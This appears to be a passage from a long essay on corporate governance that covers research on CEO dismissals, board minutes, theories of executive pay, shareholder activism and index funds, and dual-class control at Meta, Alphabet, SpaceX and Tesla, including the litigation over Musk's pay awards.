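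These rules can count too many departures as forced, or too few. Fee, Hadlock and colleagues point out in *Robust Models of CEO Turnover* (2015) that the rules treat a 59-year-old who leaves as almost surely dismissed and a 60-year-old as almost surely not. Journalists may also be more willing to call a departure forced when the company has done badly, which would make boards look more responsive to results than they are. The rules also miss gentle removals. Fortune's *Should more CEOs be fired?* (2011) gives the example of Eric Schmidt, who became executive chairman of Google when he stepped down as its chief executive. Taylor's criteria could not count that as a forced exit, whatever the reason for it.

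Jenter and Lewellen avoided sorting departures altogether. They reasoned that some chief executives leave every year even when results are excellent, because they are old, ill or tired of the job. If more of them leave when results are poor, the poor results probably caused the difference. Let *P* be the chance of a departure at a given level of performance and *P*₀ the chance at companies that are doing very well. The chance of a departure caused by performance is then

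(*P* − *P*₀) ÷ (1 − *P*₀).

In data on 2,977 American companies between 1993 and 2011, about 18.7% of chief executives left each year in the worst-performing tenth and 7.7% in the best. If 7.7% of those in the worst tenth would have left regardless of performance, about 12% of the rest left each year because of it.

Across all companies, this method attributes 38% of departures to performance. This estimate is cautious because it assumes that no departure in the best-performing tenth was related to performance. A second method, which estimates the two kinds of departure together, attributes 55% to performance. Earlier studies classified only 13% to 21% of departures as forced.

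The difference comes mainly from departures that count as voluntary under the usual rules. The rate of these departures was 6.8% a year among the very best performers and 13.7% among the very worst. Many of the chief executives who left this way were 60 or older, so they counted as retiring.

The yearly rates below differ mostly because the studies counted different things, and partly because they covered different companies and periods. The last rate is exechange's count of 134 forced exits in 2024 divided by the roughly 3,000 companies in its index.

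| Source | Companies | What it counts | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | Largest American companies, 1970–2006 | Dismissals, judged from press reports and circumstances | 2% |
| Jenter and Lewellen | S&P 1500, 1993–2010 | Forced departures under Parrino's rules | 2.8% |
| Jenter and Lewellen | S&P 1500, 1993–2011 | Departures caused by performance | 4.4% to 6.4% |
| exechange | Russell 3000, 2024 | Exits with strong signs of pressure | About 4.5% |

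The most recent figures come from the firm exechange, which counted 39.8% of departures as forced in 2025, slightly below the record of 41.6% in 2024 and far above the 18.7% of 2017. It gives each departure a point for every warning sign, such as short notice, an unusual age or a weak share price, and counts those that score eight or more out of ten as forced. The figures are useful for following changes over time, but they can't show whether weak share prices lead to dismissals, because a weak share price is one of the signs.

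Jenter and Lewellen's results weaken the case that chief executives become more entrenched the longer they serve. Under Parrino's rules, forced departures fell from 4.6% a year in a chief executive's second year to 1.0% after sixteen years in office, but departures caused by performance fell only from 7.0% to 5.3%. Founders, whom researchers usually consider well protected, were no less likely than others to leave after bad results. Much of the apparent safety of long-serving executives seems to come from counting everyone over 60 as retired. This practice may also exaggerate Coles and colleagues' finding on co-opted boards, because executives with co-opted boards have usually served longer and are therefore older.

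Boards also gave results from three years earlier about a third of the weight of the previous year's, and mostly ignored anything older. In models where a chief executive's ability never changes, the board should react less to each new disappointment as the years pass. Real boards showed little sign of this for at least the first ten years, perhaps because the job keeps changing.

However, poor performance can lead a chief executive to leave without the board dismissing him. A 63-year-old who had meant to stay until 65 may go early after two miserable years because he no longer enjoys the job. Jenter and Lewellen count his departure, and reasonably argue that the company's future depends on whether a bad match ends, not on who ends it. But who ends it matters a great deal in judging whether boards control chief executives. The true rate of dismissal is probably higher than Parrino's rules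 suggest and lower than 6.4%. Even 6.4% is only about half of the 13% that Taylor's model predicts for boards without entrenchment.

### Bad luck

A board judging its chief executive should ignore whatever he can't affect. If oil prices collapse, an oil company's board should compare him with the heads of other oil companies. *CEO turnover and relative performance evaluation* (Jenter and Kanaan, 2015) examined 3,365 changes of chief executive between 1993 and 2009 and found that boards do not fully ignore industry conditions. When an industry's performance fell from the 90th percentile to the 10th, the probability of a forced departure doubled.

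The finding is odd whether boards monitor chief executives efficiently or are captured by them. An efficient board should disregard industry-wide troubles when it judges the chief executive, and a captured board should use them as an excuse to keep the chief executive in place. Perhaps a downturn changes what the company needs from its leader, or reveals weaknesses that were hidden when business was good. Directors may also need to show that they are responding.

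Fee and colleagues tested many reasonable ways of measuring returns and classifying departures, and found that the effect of industry returns on chief executives' departures usually disappeared. Extreme returns strongly influenced some versions of the test. The link between a company's own performance and its chief executive's departure held in every version. The evidence that boards respond to bad results is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they punish bad luck.

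### What happens in the boardroom

All of this evidence comes from outside the boardroom. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013), in *What do boards really do?*, obtained the full minutes of eleven Israeli companies in which the state held a large stake. The minutes covered 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings, over a year at each company between 2007 and 2009. Schwartz-Ziv read all 4,758 pages and coded 2,459 decisions and updates by hand.

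About two-thirds of the items concerned supervision, such as audits and financial reports. Management gave the board a choice between alternatives in only 1% of cases. Boards refused all or part of what the chief executive wanted 2.5% of the time, and the directors' vote was not unanimous 3.3% of the time. Boards asked for more information or a further update on 8% of items, and took some initiative on 8.1%.

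In 63% of meetings, the board asked for more information, took an initiative or voted against the chief executive's wishes at least once. Meetings covered about six items on average, so this is roughly the share that the low rates for single items would produce. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach call the boards "active monitors", which seems fair if the emphasis is on monitoring. On business matters, boards rejected all or part of only 1% of proposals. One chief executive chose a new strategic partner himself and told the board afterward. The directors' only decision was to approve the legal papers two meetings later.

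The minutes also show that votes understate disagreement. At two companies, the board thought the chief executive's proposed budget was much too large. One board insisted on deep cuts. At the other, the chief executive replied that interference in his budget came close to a vote of no confidence, and the directors approved the budget. Only the first case counts as a disagreement in the voting figures. The second shows how a chief executive can threaten the board with its own power to dismiss him if the directors are not prepared to use it.

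Four of the eleven companies replaced their chief executive, or were doing so, during the year. At least two of these departures were dismissals that nobody outside could have recognized. One of these chief executives was good at launching projects but bad at daily management. As the operating figures got worse, he stopped reporting them to the board. After many months the directors agreed among themselves that he should go, and some of them told him so. He found a good job elsewhere, and the company publicly thanked him for his contribution. Parrino's rules would probably have classified his departure as voluntary. The directors did act in the end, but his ability to withhold bad figures gave him some of the control over information that Mace and Eisenberg described.

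These companies differ from ordinary listed ones in ways that could bias the results in either direction. Government ministers appointed the directors, and the law barred the chief executive from sitting on the board. The directors did not owe him their seats, so they should have found it easier to object. But they earned only $185 to $350 a meeting, and their reappointment did not depend on the company's results, so they had little to gain by objecting. The state owned nine of the companies outright, which ruled out hostile takeovers of those nine. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach still think the boards resemble others, because interviews at American companies have found the same reluctance to confront the chief executive. Minutes also leave out private conversations, so the study is better evidence of how rarely boards vote against a chief executive than of how much influence they have.

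### Pay as a sign of power

In *Pay without Performance* (2004), the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried used pay as their main evidence for executive power. They disputed the usual economic account, which treats a pay package as a contract that the board negotiates for the shareholders. They argued that many boards do not really negotiate, because directors want to keep their seats, like the chief executive and lose little of their own money by being generous. Under their managerial power theory, the main limit on pay is the outrage of investors and the press, so executives prefer forms of pay that outsiders find hard to notice or value, such as pensions, severance and some kinds of stock option.

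Three kinds of evidence support them. One is *pay for luck*. In 2001 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found that chief executives' pay rose about as much when the company gained from events beyond their control, such as a higher oil price, as when it did well for other reasons. Better-governed companies paid less for luck. This difference matters because any honest reasons to pay more in a boom should apply under strong and weak boards alike.

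*Backdated options* are harder to defend. A stock option lets an executive buy shares later at a fixed price, normally the market price on the day of the grant. Suppose the shares trade at $40 today but traded at $30 three weeks ago. If the company pretends that it granted a million options three weeks ago, the executive immediately gains $10 million, while the options appear in the records as granted at the market price. Erik Lie reported in 2005 that share prices tended to fall just before option grants and rise just after them, a pattern that companies could hardly have produced without hindsight or inside information. Investigations then exposed backdating at many companies. Some directors may have been deceived rather than complicit, but they still failed to supervise properly.

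Pay is also higher under weaker boards. John Core, Robert Holthausen and David Larcker found in 1999 that chief executives earned more if they also chaired the board or had appointed more of its outside directors, and that companies with this extra pay later performed worse. The higher pay at companies with co-opted or socially connected boards is consistent with this.

Pay that favors the chief executive doesn't always mean the board is captured. Taylor (2010), in *CEO Wage Dynamics*, found that chief executives receive most of the benefit when good news raises the board's opinion of them, but bear almost none of the loss when bad news lowers it. Both a captured board and a sensible board with a cautious chief executive would be expected to arrange pay this way. The sensible board would do so because the company can insure an executive against a pay cut but can't stop a rival from bidding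 for him after a success.

### Pay as the price of talent

Gabaix and Landier (2008), in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?*, explained the rise in pay without assuming that boards had failed. They assumed that a good chief executive raises a company's value by some percentage, so the same talent is worth more dollars at a larger company. The largest companies therefore bid the most for the best executives.

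Suppose one company is worth $80 billion and another $10 billion, and the better of two executives would add 0.02% more value than the other. He is worth an extra $16 million to the large company and $2 million to the small one. The large company can hire him by offering slightly over $2 million more than his rival earns. If both companies become six times as valuable while the executives' talent stays the same, the small company would pay up to $12 million extra for him, and the large company would have to beat that.

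Gabaix and Landier extended this to the whole market. They ranked companies by size and executives by talent, with *n* = 1 at the top of both lists, so that executive *n* runs company *n*. A company has no reason to change executives if the extra pay for someone slightly better equals the extra value that person would bring:

change in pay = *C* × company size × change in talent,

where *C* measures how much talent affects value. Among large companies, size is roughly *A* ÷ *n*, so the tenth largest is about a tenth the size of the largest. Nobody can measure talent directly, but a branch of statistics called extreme value theory describes how the gaps between one rank and the next change near the top of almost any large population. Adding up the gaps gives pay that is proportional to

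*A* × *n*^−(1−*β*),

where *β* describes how quickly the gaps in talent change with rank. Studies of pay have long found that it rises with roughly the cube root of company size, which makes 1 − *β* about one-third. A company eight times as large as another therefore pays its chief executive only about twice as much. But if every company grows, *A* itself rises, and pay rises in the same proportion.

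The model fits the rise in pay between 1980 and 2003, when the market value of large American companies and their chief executives' pay both rose sixfold. In the model, replacing the 250th-best chief executive with the best would raise his company's value by just 0.016%, or $4 million for a company worth $25 billion, yet the best earns more than six times as much as the 250th. Gabaix and Landier inferred the 0.016% from pay, however, by assuming that the market for executives is competitive. The figure shows that small differences in talent could justify large differences in pay, but it is not independent evidence that they do.

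The theory later passed a reasonable test. Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat, in *CEO Pay and Firm Size*, found that average company value fell by 17% and pay by 28% between 2007 and 2009. Over the next two years, value rose by 19% and pay by 22%. Part of this may be mechanical, since a company that grants the same number of shares every year pays less when its share price falls.

Managerial power theory does not easily explain why chief executives' pay soared in the same decades that boards became more independent. If managerial power explained the whole sixfold increase, the average chief executive in 2003 would have been taking about 80% of his pay improperly, which Gabaix and Landier find implausible. Other highly paid people did just as well without a captured board. *Executive Compensation and Corporate Governance in the United States* reports that top lawyers' pay rose by about the same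 percentage as that of S&P 500 chief executives, and that the top 25 hedge fund managers regularly earned more than all 500 of those chief executives combined.

The size theory does not fit earlier history well. From the end of the Second World War until the mid-1970s, American companies grew considerably, but executives' pay rose by only about 0.8% a year. The theory also cannot explain why companies hid the value of options by backdating them, or why companies with weaker boards pay more than similar companies with stronger ones. It can explain some pay for luck, because a higher oil price makes oil companies larger and talent more valuable to them, but it cannot explain why well-governed companies reward luck less.

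The two theories are more compatible than their supporters sometimes suggest. Size and competition seem to explain most of the general rise in pay, and power explains some of the differences between companies and many of the abuses. The two can also reinforce each other. Gabaix and Landier's model implies that if a few badly governed companies overpay, other companies, even those with strict boards, have to follow to keep their own executives. Neither theory explains extreme cases well, such as Tesla's pay awards to Elon Musk, and Gabaix and Landier describe theirs as a theory of average pay.

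Pay has continued to rise. The Associated Press, using figures from the research firm Equilar, reported in 2025 that the median S&P 500 chief executive received $17.1 million for 2024, nearly 10% more than the year before. Share prices also rose strongly, so supporters of either theory could have predicted the increase.

### Powerful executives and extreme results

In *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance* (2005), Renée Adams, Heitor Almeida and Daniel Ferreira tested whether executive power makes a company's performance more variable. Most studies of executive power test whether it raises or lowers average performance. They treated a chief executive as powerful if he or she had founded the company, was the only insider on the board, or also held the titles of chairman and president. Companies with powerful chief executives had more variable share returns.

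The explanation is that groups tend to compromise. Suppose five people estimate the return on a project, and each typically misses by 10 percentage points in either direction. If their errors are independent and they average their estimates, the group typically misses by only about 4.5 points. A chief executive who decides alone typically misses by 10. His average decision may be just as good as the group's, but his best and worst will be further apart. Some of the pattern may instead arise because young, risky companies are more likely to still have their founder in charge.

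This may be one reason studies of average performance so often find that executive power has little effect. A company that gives one person broad power gets his best decisions as well as his worst, so doing this is much more attractive if the board will remove him before the bad ones accumulate than if he is entrenched. But early removal helps only if the damage can still be repaired.

### When boards act

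Bad results make a chief executive's departure more likely, but boards seem to act on less bad news when they are under outside pressure. Jenter and Lewellen found many more departures caused by performance around corporate scandals, campaigns by activist investors and share sales by large institutions. Departures unrelated to performance did not increase. Around these events, a smaller fall in performance was enough for a chief executive to lose the job. The directors may have learned something new from the event, or they may have already had doubts and acted only under pressure. If they acted only under pressure, a board's willingness to act depends partly on whether anybody outside is watching. Taylor's finding that entrenchment nearly disappears at the largest companies suggests the same thing.

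Having a successor ready also helps boards supervise chief executives. According to *Changing of the Guards*, boards with succession plans learn faster about a chief executive's ability and rely mainly on information about their own company when they dismiss one. Preparing a good replacement makes a dismissal easier and, as in the bargaining model, weakens the chief executive's position before any crisis. However, the boards that write such plans may be the ones that already take supervision seriously.

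These conditions apply mainly to chief executives who are employees. *CEO Tenure, Performance and Turnover in S&P 500 Companies* (Coates and Kraakman, 2010) divides chief executives into "owners", who have large personal shareholdings, and "managers", who do not, and finds that the two groups have different patterns of tenure. Jenter and Lewellen's finding about founders does not establish how safe owners are, because many founders have sold most of their shares. A chief executive can also survive a dismissal without voting power, as Sam Altman did after OpenAI's directors dismissed him.

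## Whether shareholders can restrain a chief executive

Boards are more willing to dismiss a failing chief executive when outsiders press them to, and much of that pressure has to come from shareholders. In 1929, small shareholders had little reason to apply any. Institutions have since bought most of the stock of large American companies, and some legal scholars think this has made shareholders a check on executives again. At many technology companies, though, a founder holds most of the votes, so the other shareholders cannot remove anyone.

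### Investors who follow but seldom lead

Gilson and Gordon (2013), in *The Agency Costs of Agency Capitalism*, argue that Berle and Means's premise of dispersed ownership is now wrong. By 2011, institutions such as pension funds and mutual funds owned over 70% of the stock of the thousand largest American companies. Retirement saving had moved into private funds, and investors had learned from portfolio theory to diversify. Gilson and Gordon's *The Rise of Agency Capitalism and the Role of Shareholder Activists* (2019) reports that at many companies as few as two dozen institutions hold large combined stakes. An unhappy investor can telephone that many institutions in a day, which is much easier than writing to AT&T's 470,000 shareholders.

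But the people who run these institutions invest other people's money, which creates a second agency problem. A mutual fund attracts customers by doing better than rival funds. If it spends money on improving a company that its rivals also own, the rivals share the gain but not the cost, so a disappointed fund usually prefers to sell. Gilson and Gordon call such investors "rationally reticent", meaning that they will judge other people's proposals but are unlikely to make their own.

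Activist hedge funds make the proposals. An activist buys a modest stake, decides what the company should change and threatens to run its own candidates for the board if management refuses. Its stake is too small to win a vote alone, so it succeeds only if its plan convinces the institutions. In 2021 a new fund called Engine No. 1 won three seats on the board of ExxonMobil with about 0.02% of the shares, because the three largest index fund managers each backed at least some of its candidates. Rockefeller had needed 14.5% of the votes and a famous name to win at Standard Oil of Indiana.

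Campaigns by activist shareholders have a fairly good record, at least as measured by share prices. Alon Brav and colleagues studied American campaigns between 2001 and 2006 and found that activists got all or part of what they wanted in about two-thirds of them. Share prices rose by about 7% around the announcement, and more chief executives left afterward. Lucian Bebchuk, Brav and Wei Jiang followed about 2,000 campaigns for five years and found that the gains did not reverse, although critics had expected short-term fixes to damage the companies. The gains may be concentrated in very small companies, however. Ed deHaan, David Larcker and Charles McClure traced the positive long-term returns to the smallest fifth of targets, which were worth $22 million on average, so the returns are weak evidence about what activists can do at a company worth a trillion dollars.

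Most campaigns also never reach a vote. Coffee (2017) notes in *The Agency Costs of Activism* that management usually settles in private, partly because a contest would put the chief executive's job at risk. So an activist with a few percent of the stock can make a deal that the other shareholders have had no chance to judge, and the largest index fund managers have complained about being left out. According to Coffee, the activist may also receive benefits that the others do not. A settlement can therefore weaken a chief executive without giving most shareholders any more say.

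Shareholders can object more mildly by voting on executive pay. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires American companies to hold these votes, but the result doesn't bind the board, and typically about 90% of the votes cast favor the package. Citigroup's shareholders rejected its pay package in April 2012, and the chief executive, Vikram Pandit, left that October, though pay was not the only complaint against him. High approval is hard to interpret, since a board that fears an embarrassing vote may trim the package beforehand. Still, these votes are a weak way to remove a chief executive, because he can keep his job even if shareholders reject his pay.

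### What an index fund gains from a fight

An index fund holds every company in an index, so it cannot sell a badly run company while the company stays in the index. Bebchuk and the law professor Scott Hirst argued in *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* (2019) that the fund's investors therefore have a strong reason to want better management, but that the firm that manages the fund has very little reason to want it.

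Suppose an index fund manager holds 8% of a company worth $100 billion, and that replacing the chief executive would raise the company's value by 1%, or $1 billion. The fund's investors would gain $80 million. If the manager charges them 0.05% a year, it would collect an extra $40,000 a year. The earlier condition for oversight to be worth the trouble, *s* × *p* × *G* > *c*, therefore needs another term for the manager's fee, *f*:

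*s* × *f* × *p* × *G* > *c*.

Here *s* × *f* is 0.004%. The manager votes a block more than half the size of Rockefeller's, but its financial interest in the result is less than a three-thousandth of his. The manager collects the fee every year, so its incentive is several times larger than one year's $40,000, but a serious campaign against a large company can cost millions. Rival funds that track the same index would make the same gain, so the manager would not win customers from them either.

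Bebchuk and Hirst add that fund managers sell retirement plans to the companies whose executives they would be confronting, and that very large managers fear a political backlash if they use their influence aggressively. Bebchuk and Hirst found that the three biggest managers submitted no shareholder proposals and nominated no directors. Cheffins, drawing on the history of institutional investors, also thinks that they are still passive by default, and that the growth of index funds, which compete mainly on simplicity and low costs, will reinforce this.

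The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Voting takes little effort once somebody else has done the research, so an index fund can sensibly vote for an activist's candidates even though it would never have looked for candidates itself. Shareholders can therefore restrain a chief executive when an activist expects to make money from a change, the institutions agree with it, and their votes are enough to decide the election. If the company is doing tolerably well, an activist may never expect to make money from a change, and a founder can make sure that the institutions' votes are never enough.

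### How a tenth of the shares can carry most of the votes

Suppose a company has 100 million shares. Its founder owns 10 million supervoting shares with ten votes each, and the public owns 90 million ordinary shares with one vote each. The founder owns 10% of the shares but has 100 million of the 190 million votes, or 52.6%, which is enough to elect the whole board.

In general, someone who owns a fraction *s* of the shares, each with *k* votes, has

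*ks* ÷ (*ks* + 1 − *s*)

of the votes if everyone else's shares have one vote. This is more than half whenever *s* is greater than 1 ÷ (*k* + 1). With ten votes a share, the founder needs just over 9.1% of the company, and with twenty votes, just under 4.8%. If the company needs to issue more shares than that limit allows, it can issue ones with no vote at all, and then the founder's stake can shrink without the founder losing any control.

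Berle and Means called this control through a legal device. It gives the same kind of control as the Van Sweringens' pyramid, but with a much simpler structure. The founder in the example bears only a tenth of the loss when he wastes the company's money.

Managerial hegemony theory does not describe this founder very well. Mace's chief executives were employees who had gained influence over directors who could legally dismiss them, whereas a founder with most of the votes can replace directors who oppose him at the next election. He therefore does not need to befriend them, keep them ignorant or fill the board slowly as older members retire. Counting the independent or co-opted directors on such a board reveals little, since all of them need his votes to keep their seats. They may still give him good advice, and they owe duties to the other shareholders that a court may enforce.

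### How common supervoting shares are, and how the companies do

Ritter's *Initial Public Offerings* (2026) counts American companies that went public with two or more classes of shares, usually called dual-class companies. In 2025, 37 of the 90 operating companies that listed were dual-class (41%), compared with 10% of all those that have listed since 1980. Among technology companies, 15 of 31 were dual-class in 2025. The yearly percentages vary a lot because the numbers are small, but the dual-class share of technology listings has been above 35% in every year since 2015 except 2016.

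Ritter also calculated what investors earned by holding the shares for three years after the first day of trading. The last column compares each company's return with those of companies similar in size and in the ratio of market value to accounting value.

| Companies listed 1980–2024 | Number | Average three-year return | Compared with similar companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, dual-class | 309 | 42.7% | +18.6 points |
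| Technology, single-class | 3,025 | 19.7% | −2.4 points |
| Other, dual-class | 615 | 22.9% | −12.1 points |
| Other, single-class | 5,304 | 17.0% | −13.8 points |

These figures are evidence against the idea that supervoting shares generally ruin the people who buy ordinary shares, but they do not show that supervoting shares help. Founders with the most promising companies can demand the most control, so those companies might have done well anyway. A few very successful companies can also raise the average of 309, and the difference is small outside technology. The figures also cover only three years, while the main argument against these shares concerns what happens later.

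Bebchuk and the law professor Kobi Kastiel argued in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017) that supervoting shares should expire after a fixed period unless the other shareholders vote to extend them. Lawyers call such a term a sunset. Bebchuk and Kastiel accept that a founder may be the best person to run a young company, but this advantage tends to shrink as markets change and the founder ages. Founders also usually sell shares over time, so they bear less and less of the cost of their own mistakes. They can't be relied on to give up control when it stops being useful. If a single class of shares would make a company worth $10 billion more, a founder with a 10% stake would gain $1 billion from the change, but would refuse it if he valued control at $1.5 billion.

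Defenders of supervoting shares reply that ordinary shareholders may be too impatient. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) describes a model by Thomas Chemmanur and Yawen Jiao in which a founder chooses between a project that shows results quickly and a more valuable one that looks bad at first. A founder who could lose the company over disappointing early results may choose the quick project, and supervoting shares let him choose the better one. They also let an untalented founder coast, so the model supports them mainly for able founders in businesses where good projects take a long time to show results. Developing frontier AI might well be such a business, but investors would have to judge the founder's ability before giving him control, and they could not change their minds afterward.

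Another defense of supervoting shares is that they could make control easier to transfer. Someone who wants control of an ordinary company may have to buy a large block of stock from an incumbent who knows more about its value and holds out for a high price. If a small block carries the votes, the buyer and seller have less stock to negotiate over. But this only works if the buyer keeps the extra votes. At SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, a supervoting share generally becomes an ordinary share when its owner sells it, so a bidder who bought all of Musk's shares would generally not get his extra votes.

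The best evidence on timing supports Bebchuk and Kastiel. In a study that Adams and Ferreira review, Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste matched 563 dual-class companies with similar single-class ones. At the end of the year they listed, the dual-class companies were worth about 14% more relative to their assets, and the advantage came from companies with founders under 49 in top positions. With other characteristics held constant, the dual-class companies kept a premium for about six years and traded at a discount from the seventh year. Insiders' average ownership stake fell from 44% to 34% over the first eight years, and the later discount was mostly in companies where the gap between insiders' share of the votes and their ownership stake had widened. Only about 18% of the dual-class companies had moved to a single share class within nine years.

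None of this proves that the share structure caused the discount. Adams and Ferreira consider the literature on value inconclusive, and their own results complicate the claim that supervoting shares keep chief executives in office. In the first ten years after listing, the chief executive at the time of listing could expect to stay 6.2 years at a dual-class company and 6.5 years at a single-class one. Founders lasted 1.1 years longer than other chief executives, but whether their company was dual-class made hardly any difference.

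That is a reason not to assume that every dual-class company has a chief executive for life. But many of these chief executives did not hold the supervoting shares themselves. When the driving-technology company Mobileye listed in 2022, for example, its parent Intel kept roughly 99% of the votes, so Intel could dismiss Mobileye's chief executive about as easily as any other employee. The averages also don't distinguish founders who retire willingly from those whom the board forces out. They are therefore weak evidence about whether anyone could remove a founder who holds the votes and wants to stay.

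### Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, had about 61% of its votes with roughly 13% of its shares, according to the company's 2025 proxy statement, because his supervoting shares carry ten votes each. Meta's directors can vote to dismiss him, but he can replace them with directors who will reinstate him. Other shareholders have repeatedly proposed giving every share one vote, but the proposals fail because he votes against them.

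Alphabet, which owns Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, has three classes of shares, which carry ten votes, one vote and no votes. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold slightly more than half of the votes, but neither has been chief executive since 2019. They could replace the board that employs the current chief executive, Sundar Pichai, a hired manager, so he probably has less freedom than he would at a company with no large shareholder. Shares with extra votes make a chief executive dominant only if he holds them. At Alphabet, they also make shareholders' ability to restrain the chief executive depend on whether Page and Brin agree with each other and pay attention to the company.

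SpaceX is also an AI developer. On February 2, 2026, it acquired xAI, the maker of the Grok models, as a wholly owned subsidiary, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the amended prospectus of June 3, 2026. Musk already had most of the votes in both companies, so SpaceX accounted for the deal as a reorganization under common control. xAI had bought the social network X in 2025, and Musk had a majority of the votes in X too.

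SpaceX went public later in June and raised more than $85 billion. Musk has about 42% of the economic interest, by Adams and Ferreira's estimate, and about 82% of the votes. About 1.3 billion of his supervoting shares are restricted stock that vests only if performance and other conditions are met, but he can already vote them. These shares carry about a fifth of the company's votes, and he would have a large majority without them.

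SpaceX's charter also protects Musk in ways that ordinary supervoting shares do not. Holders of its supervoting shares, voting separately, elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, as long as even one such share exists. Musk can be removed as director, chairman or chief executive only if the holders of most of the supervoting shares agree, and he owns more than 90% of them. The Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control* points out that the board at most dual-class companies keeps the formal power to dismiss the chief executive. SpaceX's directors appear unable to dismiss Musk at all, whereas Zuckerberg's directors could dismiss him, if only for a week.

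Other rules limit what the remaining shareholders can do about Musk's control of SpaceX. As a controlled company, SpaceX does not need a majority of independent directors, and it plans not to have fully independent committees for nominations and pay. To sue the directors on the company's behalf, shareholders must own 3% of the shares, alone or together, which was about $53 billion of stock at the offering price. To make most kinds of proposal, they must also have held 3% for six months and must solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes. Everyone except Musk has only about 18% of the votes combined, so they would have to solicit him. Disputes go to a specialized Texas court or, failing that, to arbitration, and shareholders cannot combine their claims unless the company allows it.

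Before SpaceX's initial public offering, the Council of Institutional Investors, whose members include public pension funds, acknowledged that founder-led companies can create substantial value. But it asked SpaceX to issue a single class of shares, or at least to end unequal voting rights after seven years (*Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering*, 2026). The prospectus set no time limit on those rights. Institutions can in principle refuse to buy such shares, but an index fund has to buy whatever enters its index, and an active fund that stays away risks falling behind its rivals if the price rises. Competition among funds, which also discourages them from confronting managers, makes it hard for them to hold out for better terms.

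Like SpaceX, Anthropic is an AI developer whose founders have special votes. Its seven founders jointly control a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*), but a separate trust elects most of its directors.

### Tesla, where Musk had no majority

Tesla has one class of shares, and Musk has not held a majority of the votes since it went public. Semafor contrasts his control of SpaceX with his complaint that he had too little say at Tesla. If he nevertheless dominated Tesla's board, he must have done so by means other than a voting majority, which makes Tesla a better test of executive power than Meta or SpaceX.

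In January 2018, Tesla's board granted Musk stock options in twelve parts, each covering about 1% of the company's shares. To earn them all, he had to raise Tesla's market value from under $60 billion to $650 billion and meet targets for revenue or profit. The options would then be worth up to $55.8 billion. Shareholders other than Musk and his brother approved the award that March, with about 73% of their votes cast in favor. Tesla later met every target.

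Richard Tornetta, who owned nine shares, sued. In January 2024 Kathaleen McCormick, the head of Delaware's Court of Chancery, ruled for him in *Tornetta v. Musk* and canceled the award. She found that Musk had controlled Tesla for the purposes of this transaction, although he owned only 21.9% of it. She based this partly on his reputation as a "superstar CEO" and on his ties to the directors who were supposed to bargain with him, including long friendships and shared investments. The directors had barely negotiated, and the company had told shareholders that they were independent. She also doubted that Musk needed so large an incentive, because the shares he already owned would gain almost $11 billion each time Tesla's value rose by $50 billion.

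Two of the directors whose independence she questioned, Antonio Gracias and Ira Ehrenpreis, also sit on SpaceX's board. Investment funds connected to Gracias hold about 500 million SpaceX shares, according to SpaceX, although he disclaims ownership of them.

In June 2024, Tesla asked its shareholders to approve the award again and sent them McCormick's opinion with the voting papers. About 72% of the votes were in favor, again excluding those of Musk and his brother. Shareholders also voted to move the company's legal home from Delaware to Texas. That December, McCormick ruled that a vote held after a trial could not undo the trial's result, and that Tesla's description of what the vote would achieve was misleading.

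The Delaware Supreme Court restored the award in December 2025. It decided the appeal on the remedy, holding that cancellation was improper because it left Musk without pay for six years of work, and it awarded Tornetta one dollar in damages. The decision therefore does not support the view that Tesla's board had bargained properly in 2018. The outcome is still discouraging for anyone who hopes that courts will restrain a dominant chief executive, because Musk kept the whole award even though Tornetta had proved at trial that the board failed to do its job.

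In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders approved an even larger award, with more than 75% of the votes cast in favor. The plan could give Musk about 424 million more shares, roughly 12% of the company. He will receive all of them only if Tesla's value reaches $8.5 trillion and the company meets a series of profit and product targets. The shares would then be worth about $1 trillion. The two main firms that advise institutions on voting had recommended rejecting the plan. Musk's own shares counted this time, but if they were a fifth of the votes cast, about 69% of the other votes were still in favor.

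Musk wanted votes as well as money. In January 2024 he wrote that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics without about 25% of the votes, and that he would otherwise prefer to build products elsewhere. He later said, in remarks that Adams and Ferreira quote, that he did not "feel comfortable building a robot army here" if shareholders could then oust him on the advice of those same two firms. He had founded xAI in 2023, so he had somewhere else to go. Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, warned shareholders before the 2025 vote that the company might lose him if they voted no.

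### Capture or consent

The 2024 vote is the best evidence that Tesla's shareholders consented. They had a judge's detailed account of how the board had failed them, and Musk could not outvote them, yet nearly three-quarters of the votes favored paying him. Many had grown rich from the shares and may have thought he had earned the money. In *The Shareholder As Ulysses*, Stout (2003) argues that investors often give up power deliberately, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. They do so because executives and employees will commit more to a company if its shareholders cannot easily take advantage of them. The vote fits her argument rather well, since shareholders chose to pay Musk for work he had already done just after a court had said they need not.

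But her theory concerns shareholders who hand power to a board that can still refuse the chief executive, so it gives less support to an arrangement in which the board will not bargain with him. The votes are poor evidence in this case, because shareholders could only accept or reject the package they were offered.

Suppose the board could have kept Musk by offering half of the 2025 award. A shareholder believes that rejecting the full award carries a 50% chance of losing him, and that his departure would cut Tesla's share price by 30%. The expected loss from rejection is then 15%. The full award would dilute the shareholder's stake by about 11%, and only if Tesla becomes several times more valuable. Shareholders in this position would be sensible to approve the award, whether or not the board had negotiated a good deal.

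The votes probably show that shareholders really consented to keeping Musk, but not that Tesla had to pay him this much. Hermalin and Weisbach's bargaining model explains part of what happened, since a chief executive who seems irreplaceable can demand a great deal from even the strictest directors. McCormick's finding that the directors hardly tried to bargain in 2018 explains the rest. The shareholders' consent has also made later challenges harder. After moving to Texas, Tesla adopted a rule that shareholders must own 3% of the company, worth tens of billions of dollars, to sue on its behalf. Tornetta, who owned nine shares, could not sue under that rule.

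## OpenAI, where a board dismissed the chief executive and he returned

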